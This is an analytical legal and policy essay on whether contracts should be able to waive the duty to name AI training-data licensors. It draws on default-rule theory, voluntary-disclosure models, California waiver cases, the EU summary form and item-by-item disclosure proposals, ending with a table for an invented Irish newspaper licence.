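The better arguments for waiver come from contract theory. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner asked what the law should assume when a contract leaves something out. The conventional answer was a majoritarian default, the term most parties would have chosen, which saves them the cost of writing it into their contracts.

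Suppose 90 out of 100 pairs of developers and licensors want secrecy, and changing the default costs each pair $1,000 in legal fees. If the default is disclosure, 90 pairs pay a total of $90,000 to change it. If the default is secrecy, 10 pairs pay a total of $10,000. A majoritarian would therefore choose secrecy, and most parties would never need a waiver, though this calculation leaves out any effects on people who don't sign the contracts.

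Ayres and Gertner argued that the law should sometimes set a default that at least one party does not want, which they called a penalty default. To escape it, that party has to raise the matter and so reveal information to the other side or to a court.

Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who needed it as the pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under that rule, a miller who stands to lose an unusual amount from a delay has to tell the carrier in advance if he wants full protection. The carrier can then take more care or charge more. If the carrier were liable for every loss by default, the miller could stay silent and pay the same price as everyone else.

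A waivable duty to name licensors could work in the same way. The developer usually knows more than a small publisher about how valuable the archive is to its model and how much it would lose if rivals learned of the deal. If disclosure is the default, the developer has to ask for secrecy, and the publisher learns that secrecy is worth something. A developer willing to pay up to $200,000 for it may then have to pay the publisher some of that amount. If secrecy is the default, the developer gets it for free, and the publisher may never learn that it could have charged for it.

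This argument supports a disclosure duty that the parties can waive, but counts against the EU's treatment of licensed data. On the EU form, the developer can leave out the licensor's name without asking anyone, so neither party has a reason to raise the subject. A penalty default would give the licensor more information and a better bargaining position, but it would not by itself inform the public, because the developer would ask for the waiver in a private negotiation.

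The majoritarian approach has another difficulty. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, argues that some terms, such as the price, only divide the gains from a deal between the parties. No version of such a term is the most efficient, and what the parties would have agreed to depends on which of them is stronger. Disclosure is partly a term of this kind, because publicity can help one side in its next negotiation at the other's expense. If most licences are secret, the reason may be that both sides prefer secrecy or that large developers insist on it. Ben-Shahar explores filling gaps in contracts with the terms that the stronger party would have obtained, but a legislature that wanted to protect small publishers would have reason to reject that approach.

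### How hard it should be to opt out

If the law allows a waiver, it must also specify what the parties have to do to make one. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, calls these requirements "altering rules". For example, under the US commercial code, a seller can exclude the implied promise that goods are of ordinary merchantable quality only with certain wording, such as mentioning "merchantability" or saying the goods are sold "with all faults".

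A disclosure statute could allow a licence to waive the disclosure duty only if the licence mentions that duty. A general confidentiality clause would not be enough. A small publisher would then at least see what it was giving up, though it might still sign without working out what that was worth.

The statute could also penalise unclear waivers. In Wisconsin, a lender that wants more than 5 percent interest has to state the higher rate clearly in writing, and gets only 5 percent if it does not. Similarly, a developer that hid a waiver in the small print could be required to publish the licensor's name.

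Those rules protect the parties themselves. To protect outsiders, Ayres suggests that the law could make opting out harder or more expensive, so that only parties with a strong reason would do it. He calls the result a sticky default and places it between an ordinary default and a mandatory rule.

He illustrates the idea with 100 pairs of contracting parties who would all prefer some alternative to the default. Here, the default could be disclosure and the alternative secrecy. The alternative is worth $5 to each of 80 pairs and $100 to each of the other 20. Each pair that opts out of the default harms outsiders by $20, or by $25 in a second version. The law can set the cost of opting out at nothing, $5.01 or $100.01.

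| Cost of opting out | Pairs that opt out | Net gain if each opt-out harms outsiders by $20 | Net gain if each opt-out harms outsiders by $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $400 | −$100 |
| $5.01 | 20 | $1,499.80 | $1,399.80 |
| $100.01 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

In the first version, free opt-out gives the pairs a total gain of $2,400 and causes $2,000 of harm, for a net gain of $400. When opting out costs $5.01, the 80 pairs with little to gain keep the default. The other 20 gain $2,000, cause $400 of harm and spend $100.20 on opting out, for a net gain of $1,499.80. This intermediate cost produces a larger net gain than either free waiver or no waiver. A tax equal to the harm would do better still, because the money would go to the state instead of being wasted on formalities, but Ayres notes that not every lawmaker can impose one.

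The example gives supporters of waiver a good answer to the claim that harm to outsiders always justifies a mandatory rule. But it assumes that every opt-out does the same harm. With training data, the parties that most want secrecy may be the ones with the most to hide, such as a publisher that licensed photographs it did not own. If each of the 20 pairs keenest to opt out caused $150 of harm instead of $20, the sticky default would produce a net loss of $1,100.20, and a mandatory rule would be better.

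The cost of a waiver also has to deter the right people. Ayres warns that the more sophisticated party may get past a barrier that stops everyone else, and that parties who contract often can reuse what they learned the first time. A large developer could pay a lawyer once to write a valid waiver and then put it in hundreds of licences, while a small developer would have only two or three licences over which to spread the cost.

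A different opt-out rule would make the waiver itself public. Ayres points out that outsiders learn more from some ways of contracting around a default than from others. For instance, the founders of a company have to identify its directors before they can incorporate. Similarly, a disclosure law could let a developer withhold its licensors' names only if it published how many names it was withholding and what kinds of material those licensors supplied. The public would then know that a model used, say, 12 unnamed news archives, which is much more than it learns from a ticked box on the EU form. The parties would still keep the names and prices private.

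The law could also limit waivers to information that deserves protection. Hrdy and Seaman (2024) propose that courts presume employees' confidentiality agreements are unenforceable where they go beyond trade secrets. The employer would have to prove that the agreement was reasonably related to protecting legitimately secret information. Under a similar rule for licences, a developer would have to show why the name of a newspaper that licensed its work needed to stay secret. A large publisher with its own lawyers needs this protection less than an employee does, but a small licensor may be in a similar position to the employee.

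### Why developers might disclose without a legal duty

Some supporters of contractual freedom would go further and question whether the law should require disclosure at all. In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel considered why a company might disclose information about itself voluntarily. A company that sells shares wants a good price. Investors who hear nothing will suspect the worst and pay less, so a company with good news has a reason to share it.

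The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out this logic in 1981. It is now called unravelling, because one seller's disclosure puts pressure on the next to disclose, until hardly anyone can profit from staying silent.

Suppose five developers sell similar models. The share of training data that each obtained lawfully is 100 percent for developer A, 75 for B, 50 for C, 25 for D and 0 for E. Customers will pay more for a model with a higher share, perhaps because they worry about lawsuits. They know the five figures but not which developer has which. Each developer can prove its own figure for free and cannot lie about it.

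If none of the five discloses its share, customers assume that each has the average, which is 50 percent. A can do better by disclosing its 100 percent. Customers then know that the others average only 37.5 percent, so B discloses too, and the average for the remaining three falls again.

| Developers still silent | Average share that customers assume | Next to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E | 50% | A, with 100% |
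| B, C, D and E | 37.5% | B, with 75% |
| C, D and E | 25% | C, with 50% |
| D and E | 12.5% | D, with 25% |
| E | 0% | Nobody |

B could have disclosed at the same time as A, since 75 is also above 50, but the outcome would have been the same. By the end, E has nothing to gain from disclosing, and customers correctly infer that its share is zero. They now know all five developers' shares, even though no law required disclosure.

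Supporters of waiver like this result because it makes the legal duty less important. If the parties waive it, a developer with good sources will still want to advertise them, and customers will draw their own conclusions about developers that don't. Easterbrook and Fischel expected outside auditors and laws against fraud to make sellers' claims believable, so their argument does not assume that sellers are honest. Whether securities markets work this way remains disputed.

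### Where unravelling may stop

The result depends on conditions that may not hold for training data. One condition is that proof is free, when in fact it costs money. Suppose it costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 15 percentage points. D would gain only 12.5 points by disclosing, so it stays silent along with E. If proof costs 30 points, C also stays silent, because it would gain only 25.

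Training data is also hard to verify because outsiders usually cannot inspect it and people disagree about what "lawfully sourced" means. A developer that relies on fair use could describe a fully scraped dataset as 100 percent lawful. If BSA is right that developers cannot match items in a dataset to their owners, developers would also struggle to prove which items they had permission to use.

Supporters could reply that a developer should advertise a narrower claim, such as the share of its text that it obtained under licence. An auditor could read the licences in confidence and compare the size of the licensed files with that of the whole dataset, without knowing who owned the rest. This seems feasible, though it would not show that each licensor had the right to license everything it supplied.

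Unravelling also needs an audience that cares about the information and can punish silence. Investors can do so by paying less for a share. But someone who uses a free chatbot may care mostly about the quality of its answers, and a photographer who suspects that a developer used her pictures may not be a customer at all. If only one customer in ten cares where the data came from, A gains about 5 points instead of 50 by disclosing. That is less than the proof cost of 15 points, so even A stays silent.

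Investors may prefer a developer without licences. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an investor in Suno, the AI music company, who said he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started out with record label deals. He thought it needed to build its product without constraints. Suno later settled with Warner Music and signed a licensing deal with it. So the pressure to license came from a record label with the means to sue, after Suno had already raised money.

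Supporters of voluntary disclosure have their strongest case with business customers. A bank or film studio that builds products on a model may worry that a court will restrict the model's use, and it can ask about training data before it signs. But it can also ask for the answer in confidence, or for a promise that the developer will cover any losses from copyright claims. Either would satisfy the customer without telling the public anything. OpenAI sells to many businesses, yet it answered "Other" to the EU form's question about whether it held licences.

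The last condition is that developers are free to disclose, which a licence can prevent. Suppose A obtained all its data under licences that forbid it to reveal anything about them. B still discloses, and so does C, because its 50 percent is higher than the average of about 44 percent for A, C, D and E. The average for the remaining three is about 42 percent, so D, which has only 25 percent, no longer wants to disclose. A's silence benefits D and E and hurts A, which paid for all its data, because customers can't tell a developer with a confidentiality clause from one with something to hide.

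Supporters can reply that A should have negotiated a better clause. It could have asked to publish what share of its data it licensed, without names or prices, and most licensors would have little reason to refuse. If A did not ask, perhaps it did not think customers would pay more for the information. This reply is reasonable for a developer whose customers care about its sources, but it does not help one that signed its licences before customers began to ask and now needs every licensor's consent.

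Even defenders of mandatory disclosure have accepted part of the case for leaving disclosure to the market. The law professor Schwartz quotes John Coffee, who wrote one of the classic defences of mandatory disclosure in 1984, as conceding that the theory of voluntary disclosure has "some validity" when a company first sells its shares to the public. The company then has to persuade investors to give it money. A developer launching a new model for business customers is in a somewhat similar position, and has more reason to talk about its training data at launch than after those customers depend on the model.

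But complete unravelling would still reveal only what customers want to know. In the example, they learn that B obtained 75 percent of its data lawfully, but nobody learns whose work is in it. Supporters of waiver could accept that people who never signed the licence should have a separate right to request information, and that a newspaper could not waive it for them. The photographer could then ask the developer about her own pictures while the newspaper's name stayed private. A researcher who wanted to know which newspapers a model was trained on would have no work of her own to ask about, and would depend on what the parties chose to publish.

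## The case for a duty that no contract can waive

Opponents of waiver think a researcher outside the contract should not have to depend on what the parties choose to publish. If the law requires a developer to inform the public, the developer owes her that information, and she has not agreed to give it up.

A newspaper that licenses its archive can give up its own claim to information, but not the claims of people who did not sign the license. Debts work in a similar way. If Ann owes Ben $100, Ann and Carla cannot cancel the debt by agreeing that Ann need not pay, because Carla can forgive only what Ann owes her.

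This argument is strongest against a waiver clause in a contract. It is weaker against a licensing exemption, because a legislature that creates a duty can also limit it. Opponents of an exemption therefore have to argue that it defeats the duty's purpose.

### An example with 1,000 outsiders

Suppose secrecy about a licence is worth $3,000 to the developer and the newspaper together, but costs 1,000 outsiders $5 each, perhaps in time spent trying to find out whether the developer has their work. The outsiders lose $5,000 in total, so secrecy does $2,000 more harm than good. The developer and the newspaper choose it anyway because they receive the $3,000 and bear none of the loss.

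In theory, the outsiders could each contribute $4 and offer the parties $4,000 to give up a secret worth $3,000, which would leave everyone better off. But finding and contacting 1,000 people would probably cost more than $5 each. Anyone who refused to contribute could still read the disclosure, so each outsider has a reason to let the others pay. Many would not know that disclosure mattered to them. In a survey for the UK government that Kochetkov cites, 22 percent of artists reported that their work had been used to train AI, while 63 percent were unsure.

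The result changes if secrecy costs each outsider only $2. The total loss is then $2,000, less than the $3,000 the parties gain, so a ban on waiver would do more harm than good.

| Loss to each outsider | Total loss to outsiders | Gain to the parties | Net effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $3 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| $2 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |

The parties choose secrecy in every row, so their agreement does not show that secrecy is worth its cost. They may know better than a legislature what secrecy is worth to them, but they have no reason to find out what it costs anyone else. The opt-out costs that Ayres proposes would not help either, because the parties gain $3,000 however much outsiders lose, so a given cost deters either all of these deals or none of them.

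A legislature that cannot tell which deals do net harm has to choose one rule for all of them. Suppose outsiders lose $5 each in 40 deals out of 100 and $2 each in the other 60. Secrecy then does $80,000 of net harm in the 40 and $60,000 of net good in the 60, so banning waiver is better than allowing it. If the split is 30 and 70, allowing waiver is better. With these figures, a ban is better whenever more than a third of deals do net harm. Real losses are hard to measure, partly because the people who bear them often don't know about the deal.

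Some opponents of waiver would argue that if the law entitles a photographer to information, a newspaper has no right to sign that entitlement away, whether she loses $2 or $5.

### Why developers disclose too little

In *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984), John Coffee made a related argument about companies that sell shares. He treated information about a company as something like a public good, which markets underproduce because many people can use it at once and whoever produces it struggles to charge them all. He also thought that investors waste effort when each of them searches for the same facts, and that a duty to disclose can spare them that work.

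Training data raises the same problem. Picture agencies may want to know which newspapers have licensed archives to a developer, because those archives may contain the agencies' pictures. If 200 agencies each spend $500 trying to find out, they spend $100,000 in total. The developer has the contracts on file and could publish the names for perhaps $2,000, but only the agencies would save money if it did.

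Coffee was writing about investors, whose research helps set a share price that everyone can see. Training data has no comparable price, so that part of his case does not apply to it. His claim that sellers disclose too little still applies, because it requires only that much of the benefit of disclosure goes to people who don't pay for it. That claim supports creating a duty to disclose, not preventing contracts from waiving it. But if a legislature creates the duty because developers would otherwise disclose too little, letting a developer and a licensor waive it brings the problem back.

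### Who needs to know about licensed data

In its notice, the European Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the agreements. In effect, it treats the licensor's knowledge as a substitute for publication. Yet in paragraphs 7 to 12, it lists several groups that the summary should help, and most of them learn nothing from what a licensor knows.

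The licensor's knowledge helps only that licensor enforce its copyright. A photographer who sold a newspaper a single use of a picture may still need the summary, because the newspaper could have included the picture in its archive without the right to license the picture.

The Commission also wants the summary to help people exercise their data protection rights. A woman named in an old court report might want a developer to delete it. Developers must still give her the information that data protection law requires, so she can write to the developer directly. But she first needs some reason to suspect that it has the report. The form includes a question about personal data in a little-known dataset from a broker, but none about personal data in a licensed archive, which could contain the same court report.

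Companies that build products on a model should be able to judge how diverse its data is, to guard against discrimination. The form's overall description of languages and content types partly meets this need. But a company building a recruitment tool would not learn from it that a single publisher had supplied all the model's Portuguese press articles.

The Commission says researchers should be able to evaluate a model's limitations and the harms associated with its data. A researcher studying how a chatbot describes a strike would want to know whether the licensed news it was trained on came from newspapers with the same owner. The publishers know, but they have no duty to tell the researcher and may have promised not to.

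The Commission's remaining aim is more competitive markets. Its examples concern user data and models trained on the output of other models, so it may not have had licences in mind. But secrecy about licences can affect competition too. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) argue in *Sufficiently detailed?*, a proposal from the nonprofits Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, that secrecy can help large developers obtain preferential deals and prevent smaller ones from finding good sources. Supporters of waiver object that disclosure could let rivals approach the same licensors. That would benefit the rivals, and perhaps a licensor that receives a second offer.

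The Commission can reasonably reply that it also had to protect trade secrets. Under paragraph 18 of the notice, developers have to give specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. On this reading, the Commission mentioned the licensors' knowledge only to explain why it could protect secrets here without weakening copyright much.

Trade secrets are the better reason for secrecy, but they justify less of it than the form allows. The form lets developers leave out a licensor's name even when the deal is public. In most cases, developers could also describe licensed archives the way they already describe little-known datasets from brokers, without revealing the supplier.

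### Laws made for a public reason

Courts have often had to decide which legal protections people can sign away. California courts apply *Section 3513* of the state's Civil Code (2024), which lets people waive a law made solely for their benefit but not one made for a public reason.

Many laws fit neither description neatly, because they help both particular people and the public. The Supreme Court of California faced such a law in *Bickel v. City of Piedmont* (1997). Two homeowners applied to build a second storey, then asked for more time to revise their plans. State law treated an application as approved if the city missed a deadline, and when the city eventually turned them down, they argued that the deadline had already passed.

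The court found, by four votes to three, that the homeowners had waived the deadline. The deadline existed mainly to protect applicants from official delay, and the majority considered the benefit to neighbours and taxpayers "merely incidental". The ruling helps supporters of waiver because it means a law can benefit the public and still be waivable.

But the judges required that a waiver be voluntary and not seriously compromise the law's public purpose. They also defined waiver as intentionally giving up a known right, which a photographer cannot do if she has never heard of the licence.

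The Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result in *DeBerard Properties, Ltd. v. Lim* (1999). Two buyers had bought a shopping centre for $3.2 million, partly on credit from the seller. When they could not keep up the payments, the seller cut their interest rate from 10 to 5 percent. In return, the buyers gave up a legal protection that stops a seller who has lent to a buyer in this way from suing for any debt the property fails to cover.

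The judges refused to enforce the waiver, even though the buyers were sophisticated, because one of the primary purposes of the protection was to stabilise the state's economy. They used the general test from *Bickel*, although the legislature had by then overridden the court's reading of the permit law in that case.

AB 2013 looks more like the law in *DeBerard*, because developers owe the information to everyone. The bill's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to "better evaluate if they have confidence" in an AI system, according to *AB 2013*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie. California has since told the Ninth Circuit that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If a court agreed that informing the public was a primary purpose, even a party with good lawyers,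 such as The New York Times, could not waive the duty.

*Cal. Water Resources etc. Committee v. Betts* (1963), a Supreme Court of California case about state water bonds, also supports this view. The bonds included a clause in which buyers accepted changes to how the state could spend its water revenue, some of which state law reserved to repay a public fund. The court upheld the clause because a change at the fund's expense would still need new legislation. On the repayment itself, it found that the buyers "have no right in the matter which they can waive". A newspaper that tried to waive publication under AB 2013 would be in much the same position.

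A developer might point instead to the California Civil Code's *Section 3268* (2009), which lets parties to contracts waive the benefit of earlier provisions in the same part of the code. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reports that the legislature put AB 2013 in Part 4 of Division 3, which seems to be the part Section 3268 covers. But Section 3268 concerns the rights and obligations of parties to contracts, while a developer owes the duty in AB 2013 whether or not it has a contract with anyone. The section also excludes waivers that are against public policy.

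A court would therefore probably not enforce a licence term that bars a developer from publishing what AB 2013 requires. But Section 3513 does not settle whether AB 2013 requires developers to publish licensors' names.

US federal courts apply a similar rule, even when people sign away money they are owed. In the Supreme Court case *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a bank had not paid a night watchman for his overtime. Two years after he left, it paid him the $423.16 it owed, and in exchange he released it from all other claims. Federal law entitled him to the same amount again because the bank had paid late. He sued for it and won despite the release.

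The Court held that people cannot waive a right that Congress granted in the public interest if doing so would defeat Congress's policy. The statute did not mention waiver, and the judges refused to treat that omission as permission. If Congress passed the CLEAR Act without a clause on waiver, a developer could not assume that its licensors were free to waive the public notice. US securities statutes avoid this uncertainty by expressly making such waivers void, but the text of AB 2013 that AGORA reproduces has no such clause.

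The watchman's case differs from a data licence in ways that help both sides of the argument. The judges relied on employees' weak bargaining power and on the danger that low wages and long hours posed to the nation's health. A large publisher has the bargaining power to protect itself, and a missing name in a public summary will not leave anyone unable to pay the rent. But the watchman had tried to give up money that the bank owed him, while a newspaper that waives a public duty gives up something the developer owes to other people. That is harder to defend, however strong the newspaper's position.

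### Authors whose publishers signed for them

The people who wrote a licensed work may not be party to the licence. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of about $10 million. That July, academics complained to The Bookseller, a trade magazine, that the publisher had neither told them about the deal nor let them opt out. They could complain because Informa had mentioned the deal in an update for investors, and if the licence had been secret, they might never have found out.

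Publishers may be entitled to sign such deals, because academics often transfer their copyright. Kochetkov points out that many working authors do not own the copyright in their work, whereas the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts are designed for copyright owners. The TRAIN Act would also cover "beneficial" owners, who may include authors who still earn royalties. But a historian who signed over an article for nothing might have no right to a subpoena. If her publisher could also waive public disclosure in a contract she was not party to, she would have neither way of finding out whether her article was used for training.

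EU copyright law already protects authors from some secrecy of this kind. Under Article 19 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, a publisher that acquires an author's rights must report to her at least once a year on how it has exploited her work, including "all revenues generated and remuneration due". If the publisher has licensed the work to another company and lacks some of the information, she can request it from that company, which the publisher must identify. Under Article 23, a contract term that prevents any of this cannot be enforced against her.

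Suppose a novelist in France has a publisher that licenses her books to a developer and promises to keep the developer's name secret. If she needs information that only the developer has, the publisher must name the developer despite its promise. The directive's preamble lets her and the publisher agree to keep what she learns confidential, as long as she can still use it to exercise her rights under the directive.

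This is the closest precedent in copyright law for a disclosure duty that no contract can waive. The author is not a party to the licence between the publisher and the developer, so their secrecy clause does not bind her. But the duty protects only authors and performers who have licensed or transferred their rights, so it does not help a researcher, or a photographer whose picture a newspaper used without permission.

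Article 19 has other limits. EU countries can relax the duty where the burden would be disproportionate to the revenue, or where the author made only a minor contribution to a work. The UK, where Taylor & Francis is based, never implemented the directive. Kochetkov adds that the provision suits established licensing relationships better than the mass collection of works for AI training.

### Who wants fuller disclosure

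The European Parliament called for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training" in a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, which Kochetkov describes. That wording would cover licensed works as well as scraped ones. The Parliament also wanted the list to cover later uses of the same content, such as fine-tuning, and transparency duties to extend to companies that deploy AI systems.

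An itemised list would disclose much more than the names of licensors. The photographer could use it to check whether her picture was in the training data, which she could not do with a newspaper's name alone. But it would be open to BSA's objection that developers often cannot match the items in a dataset to their owners. And because it covers only copyright-protected content, it might not help people whose personal details appear in other material.

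Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) supports parts of this case. It explains that rights holders who want to sue must first prove that a developer used their work, and that those who would rather sell a licence need to know whether developers are using it or plan to. But Matulionyte finds that publishing neither whole datasets nor summaries works well for every kind of data, partly because of trade secrets and privacy, and proposes a more flexible approach.

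Warso and colleagues' June 2024 blueprint for the EU form would have required developers to identify the source of licensed data and state whether the licence was exclusive. Developers would also have had to list their datasets and give each one's share of the total. They could have protected trade secrets, but not used them as a blanket justification for withholding information. The form that the Commission published 13 months later includes none of these details for licensed data.

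These proposals address how much the law should require, not whether a contract can change those requirements. But a duty to name every licensor would achieve little if each licensor could waive it, so anyone who wants the names disclosed for the benefit of outsiders also has good reason to oppose waiver.

The blueprint does not mention licence prices. A photographer who wants to know whether a developer has her pictures does not need to know what the newspaper charged for them, unless she wants to claim a share of the fee.

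## The case for waiving some items and not others

When a newspaper licenses its archive to an AI developer, the price matters mainly to the two of them, but the newspaper's name matters to anyone whose work may be in the archive. The middle position is therefore that the law should decide item by item what must be disclosed, instead of making the whole deal public or letting the parties keep all of it private. A statute would list the facts that developers must always publish and the facts that the parties may agree to withhold, and a contract could not change either list.

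The EU form already requires different details for different kinds of source. *EU Training Data Transparency*, a commentary from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, supports this approach, warning that a single format for web pages, licensed archives and user data could obscure the facts that matter most for each. It also interprets the AI Act as requiring due consideration for trade secrets, "but not an absolute deference". Supporters of the middle position would apply the same reasoning to the separate terms of a single licence.

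### Publishing names but not prices

The simplest compromise is to publish who supplied the data and keep the price private. Some rights holders ask for little more than that. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) describes a ten-point disclosure model from two UK collecting societies, DACS and PICSEL, and a think tank. Developers would publish each dataset's sources and owners, the legal basis for using it, its share of the training data and seven other items, but not what they paid.

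Some rights holders are still interested in prices. Reema Selhi of DACS told the committee that they need some information to know "what the value of that licence is". People disagree about whether published prices would help them. Publishing only part of a contract is at least feasible, since US companies that file important contracts with the securities regulator can already redact some terms.

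The compromise fails when readers can work out the private facts from the published ones. If a newspaper group's annual report shows €2 million of income from AI licences, and only one developer has named the group as a licensor, anyone can estimate what that developer paid. The compromise also fails when the name itself is the valuable secret. And publishing only the name may give outsiders too little information. A photographer who sold pictures to a newspaper in 2011 needs to know whether the licence covers photographs, and from which years.

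### Publishing later

Delayed disclosure suits information that loses its commercial value over time. Suppose that keeping a licensor's name private is worth €60,000 to the parties in the first year, €20,000 in the second and €5,000 in the third, and costs outsiders €25,000 a year. A one-year delay produces a net gain of €35,000, but a three-year delay produces only €10,000 because outsiders lose more than the parties gain in the second and third years.

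The calculation changes if outsiders lose most at the beginning. If the first year of secrecy costs them €70,000, even a one-year delay does €10,000 of net harm. Large early losses are plausible for training data because researchers want to study a model while people are using it, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time it names the sources. Late disclosure can also hurt people who want to sue. US copyright owners generally have three years to bring a claim. Many courts count those years from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it, but an owner who learns of it late may have to argue about whether she should have known earlier.

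Developers already get some delay, because the EU and California require disclosure when a developer releases a model, not when it signs a licence. Rivals therefore can't use the disclosures to copy its choice of sources before the launch. A longer delay has a practical problem, since the developer might forget to publish or go out of business. The developer could avoid this by giving the source's name to a regulator at the start and setting a date for the regulator to publish it.

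### Telling a regulator instead of the public

EU law already combines public and confidential disclosure. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to publish a summary and to keep technical documentation, which they must give to the AI Office or national authorities on request. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires this documentation to include at least the "type and provenance of data", the number of data points and how the developer obtained and selected the data. *Article 78*, on the same site, requires officials to protect any trade secrets and confidential business information they receive. Confidentiality clauses with the usual exception for legal duties need not prevent this disclosure.

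Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can record this information on a Model Documentation Form. The form shows whether information is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD. This is a working example of an item-by-item approach, although the recipients don't include rights holders or the public.

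Under ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, developers give the AI Office only the parts of the completed form that it requests and needs for its work. The House of Lords committee describes the entry on provenance as covering, for example, whether the developer crawled or licensed the data. A developer might therefore complete the form without naming its licensors, though the office could ask for the names separately.

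Confidential disclosure also has a gap for open models. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and certain other details, are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the summary. If the EU moved an item from the summary to the documentation, nobody would be entitled to receive it for most open models.

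In March 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee suggested that rights holders could ask a regulator whether a developer had used their content, so that the developer would not have to publish its whole dataset. It recommended that the UK government explore requiring commercial developers to give a regulator more detailed information in confidence. The committee meant this to supplement publication, since it also called for legally binding duties on large developers and for more detailed reporting than the EU summary requires.

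Evidence to the committee gives this some support. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Sussex, said developers could feasibly keep records of their data sources but that publishing the full list would raise commercial concerns. A regulator could use the records without publishing them.

Instead of asking the regulator to search for her pictures, a freelance photographer could send it a list of the newspapers she had worked for, and it could check that list against the developer's licensors. This would avoid much of BSA's objection about matching items in a dataset to their owners. But a match would show only that the developer had licensed a newspaper's archive, not that her pictures were in it. The regulator would also have to decide whether to tell her which newspaper had matched, though a photographer who had listed only one would know anyway.

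Two cabinet ministers suggested to the committee that they were willing to consider the idea further. On transparency, the government's report of 18 March proposed only to monitor other countries' rules and work with industry on best practice, according to DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026). The technology trade body techUK (2026) disagreed with the committee's recommendations.

### Telling an auditor

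Developers could also give the information to a private auditor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, though for a different purpose, "to monitor model safety".

The companies are carrying out an accord that they reached with President Trump on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's main terms, under which auditors will assess whether each company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls cover what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and whether the models break into computer systems. The quoted terms do not mention training data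 or licences.

An auditor might still want to examine some licensed data. If a developer licensed an archive of virology journals, for example, the auditor might check what a model could learn from it about dangerous viruses. But under these terms the auditor would have no reason to check whether the publisher had the right to license the articles.

The auditors that AI labs hire under the White House accord will report to a committee of each lab's own board. The commitments are voluntary, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing them (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is therefore no substitute for disclosing licensed data to a regulator.

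A legislature could require auditors to check training data as well, but it would have to specify what they certify. Counting a developer's licences is fairly easy, while confirming that every licensor owned what it supplied could take years. Matulionyte finds that certifying datasets raises problems of cost, feasibility and effectiveness. The auditor's independence would also be in question if the developer chose and paid it.

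### Publishing the waiver

The remaining technique is to let the parties withhold an item only if they say publicly that they have done so. This builds on the idea from Ayres that a developer could keep its licensors' names private if it disclosed how many it was withholding. A public notice might read, "One regional newspaper archive, text and photographs, name withheld until 1 March 2028 for commercial reasons."

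Such notices would let readers distinguish a developer that withholds the names of 4 of its 60 licensors from one that withholds 58. The photographer would also learn that a regional newspaper archive was in the training data, which would give her a reason to ask the regulator about her clients.

It is difficult to decide how much the notice should reveal. "News content" would tell readers almost nothing, while "a daily newspaper in Luxembourg with photographs from the 1920s" might identify the licensor to anyone who knows the local press. Developers might also add the same notice to every licence. The law could discourage this by charging for each waiver or capping the share of licensors that a developer may leave unnamed. A cap would be hard on a developer with only two licences, so it might need an exception for developers with few licences.

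### One licence, item by item

The licence below is invented, and the treatments illustrate the approach rather than describe any current law. A group of 12 regional newspapers in Ireland grants a large developer a three-year, non-exclusive licence to its archive for €1.8 million. The archive contains 4 million articles and 900,000 photographs from 1995 to 2025, including court reports and death notices. The developer may train models on the archive but may not reproduce articles or pass the files on.

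| Item | Who outside the deal needs it | What publication costs the parties | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the deal | Anyone asking whether the developer pays for data | Very little | Publish; no waiver |
| Licensor's name | Freelancers with work in the archive; researchers | Rivals may approach the group; its journalists may object | Publish; parties may delay for one year with a public notice |
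| Type of content | Freelancers; companies building on the model | Very little | Publish; no waiver |
| Dates | Freelancers checking whether their work falls within the period | Little for the archive's dates; the licence's expiry date tells rivals when to make an offer | Publish the archive's dates; parties may withhold the expiry date |
| Volume | Researchers; companies checking the balance of sources | Exact figures may help rivals copy the developer's mix of data | Publish a range; give the regulator the exact figure |
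| Price | Other publishers; authors owed a share | May weaken either side in its next negotiation | Parties may withhold; regulator may ask |
| Exclusivity | Rival developers; competition authorities | Little here; more if the deal were exclusive | Publish; no waiver |
| Limits on use | Freelancers whose own contracts restrict how the newspapers use their work | May reveal what the developer plans to build | Give the regulator the terms |
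| Personal data | People named in court reports and other articles | Some extra requests for deletion | Publish that the archive contains it; no waiver |

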